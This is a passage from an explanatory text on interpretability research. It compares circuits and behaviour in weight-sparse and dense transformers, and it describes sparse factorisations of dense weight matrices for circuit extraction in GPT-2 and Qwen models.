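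In one example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, the dense and 75%-sparse models followed the same broad path but used different components. Early layers read the relevant premises, a middle stage selected what to attend to, and a later attention layer passed the result to the output. The models share an algorithm at that level of description, but many ways of solving the problem would fit such a general description.

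Draye and colleagues give a smaller example, with transformers trained to add two-digit numbers. In the sparse model, the first layer attends to the two digits it has to add, and the next layer attends to the carry when there is one. In the dense model, attention spreads over nearly all positions. Both models give the right sums, and the dense model might still add digit by digit and keep track of the carry in a less visible way. To test this, one could look for a direction that represents the carry in the dense model, change the activation along it and see whether the next digit changes by one.

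Behavioural tests can compare models without matching their components. As with Gao and colleagues' long bracketed lists, though, a shared failure is strong evidence of a shared algorithm only if other algorithms would avoid it. Sheng and Fu's dense and 75%-sparse models solved about 96% of problems like those in their training, but averaged 0.4% on proofs with deeper nesting. Models with different algorithms could also fail on such proofs if neither had seen them in training.

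Comparisons of behaviour, like comparisons of circuit overlap, need a baseline of several dense runs, because a single seed can produce an unusual failure. With one seed, the dense model solved only 53.5% of problems of the form "(p and q) or r", while the 75%-sparse model solved all of them. But the three dense models averaged about 94% over all nine kinds of problem, which suggests that the other two solved nearly everything. The failure therefore seems to have come from that seed rather than from dense training.

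Circuit overlap and behaviour are most informative when compared together. If dense models consistently share more components with each other than with sparse models, and only the sparse models make the mistakes expected from their circuits, that would be strong evidence that the penalty changed the computation. If sparse and dense models make the same unusual mistakes using different components, the penalty has probably kept the same algorithm but changed which components carry it out. Neither Draye and colleagues nor Sheng and Fu ran this combined test.

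### Sparse factors of the original weights

Someone who wants to explain an existing dense model can also leave it as it is and look for a sparse description of its weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can search for circuits among these units, much as they would in a weight-sparse model. Yan and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 and on Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, replacing one matrix at a time. Their circuits typically needed fewer connections than those found with methods such as transcoders, when the replacements caused an equal loss of accuracy.

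The dense model's computation stays the same, so the main risk is describing it wrongly. For a single matrix, one can measure the error directly by comparing the outputs of W and AB on real text. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 at once, the errors could accumulate, so they trained the nonzero entries of A and B further to predict text well. This training rewards good predictions whether or not the computation stays close to GPT-2's. A fully replaced model could therefore drift from the original in the same way as a model trained with a penalty, and would need the same comparison with the original.
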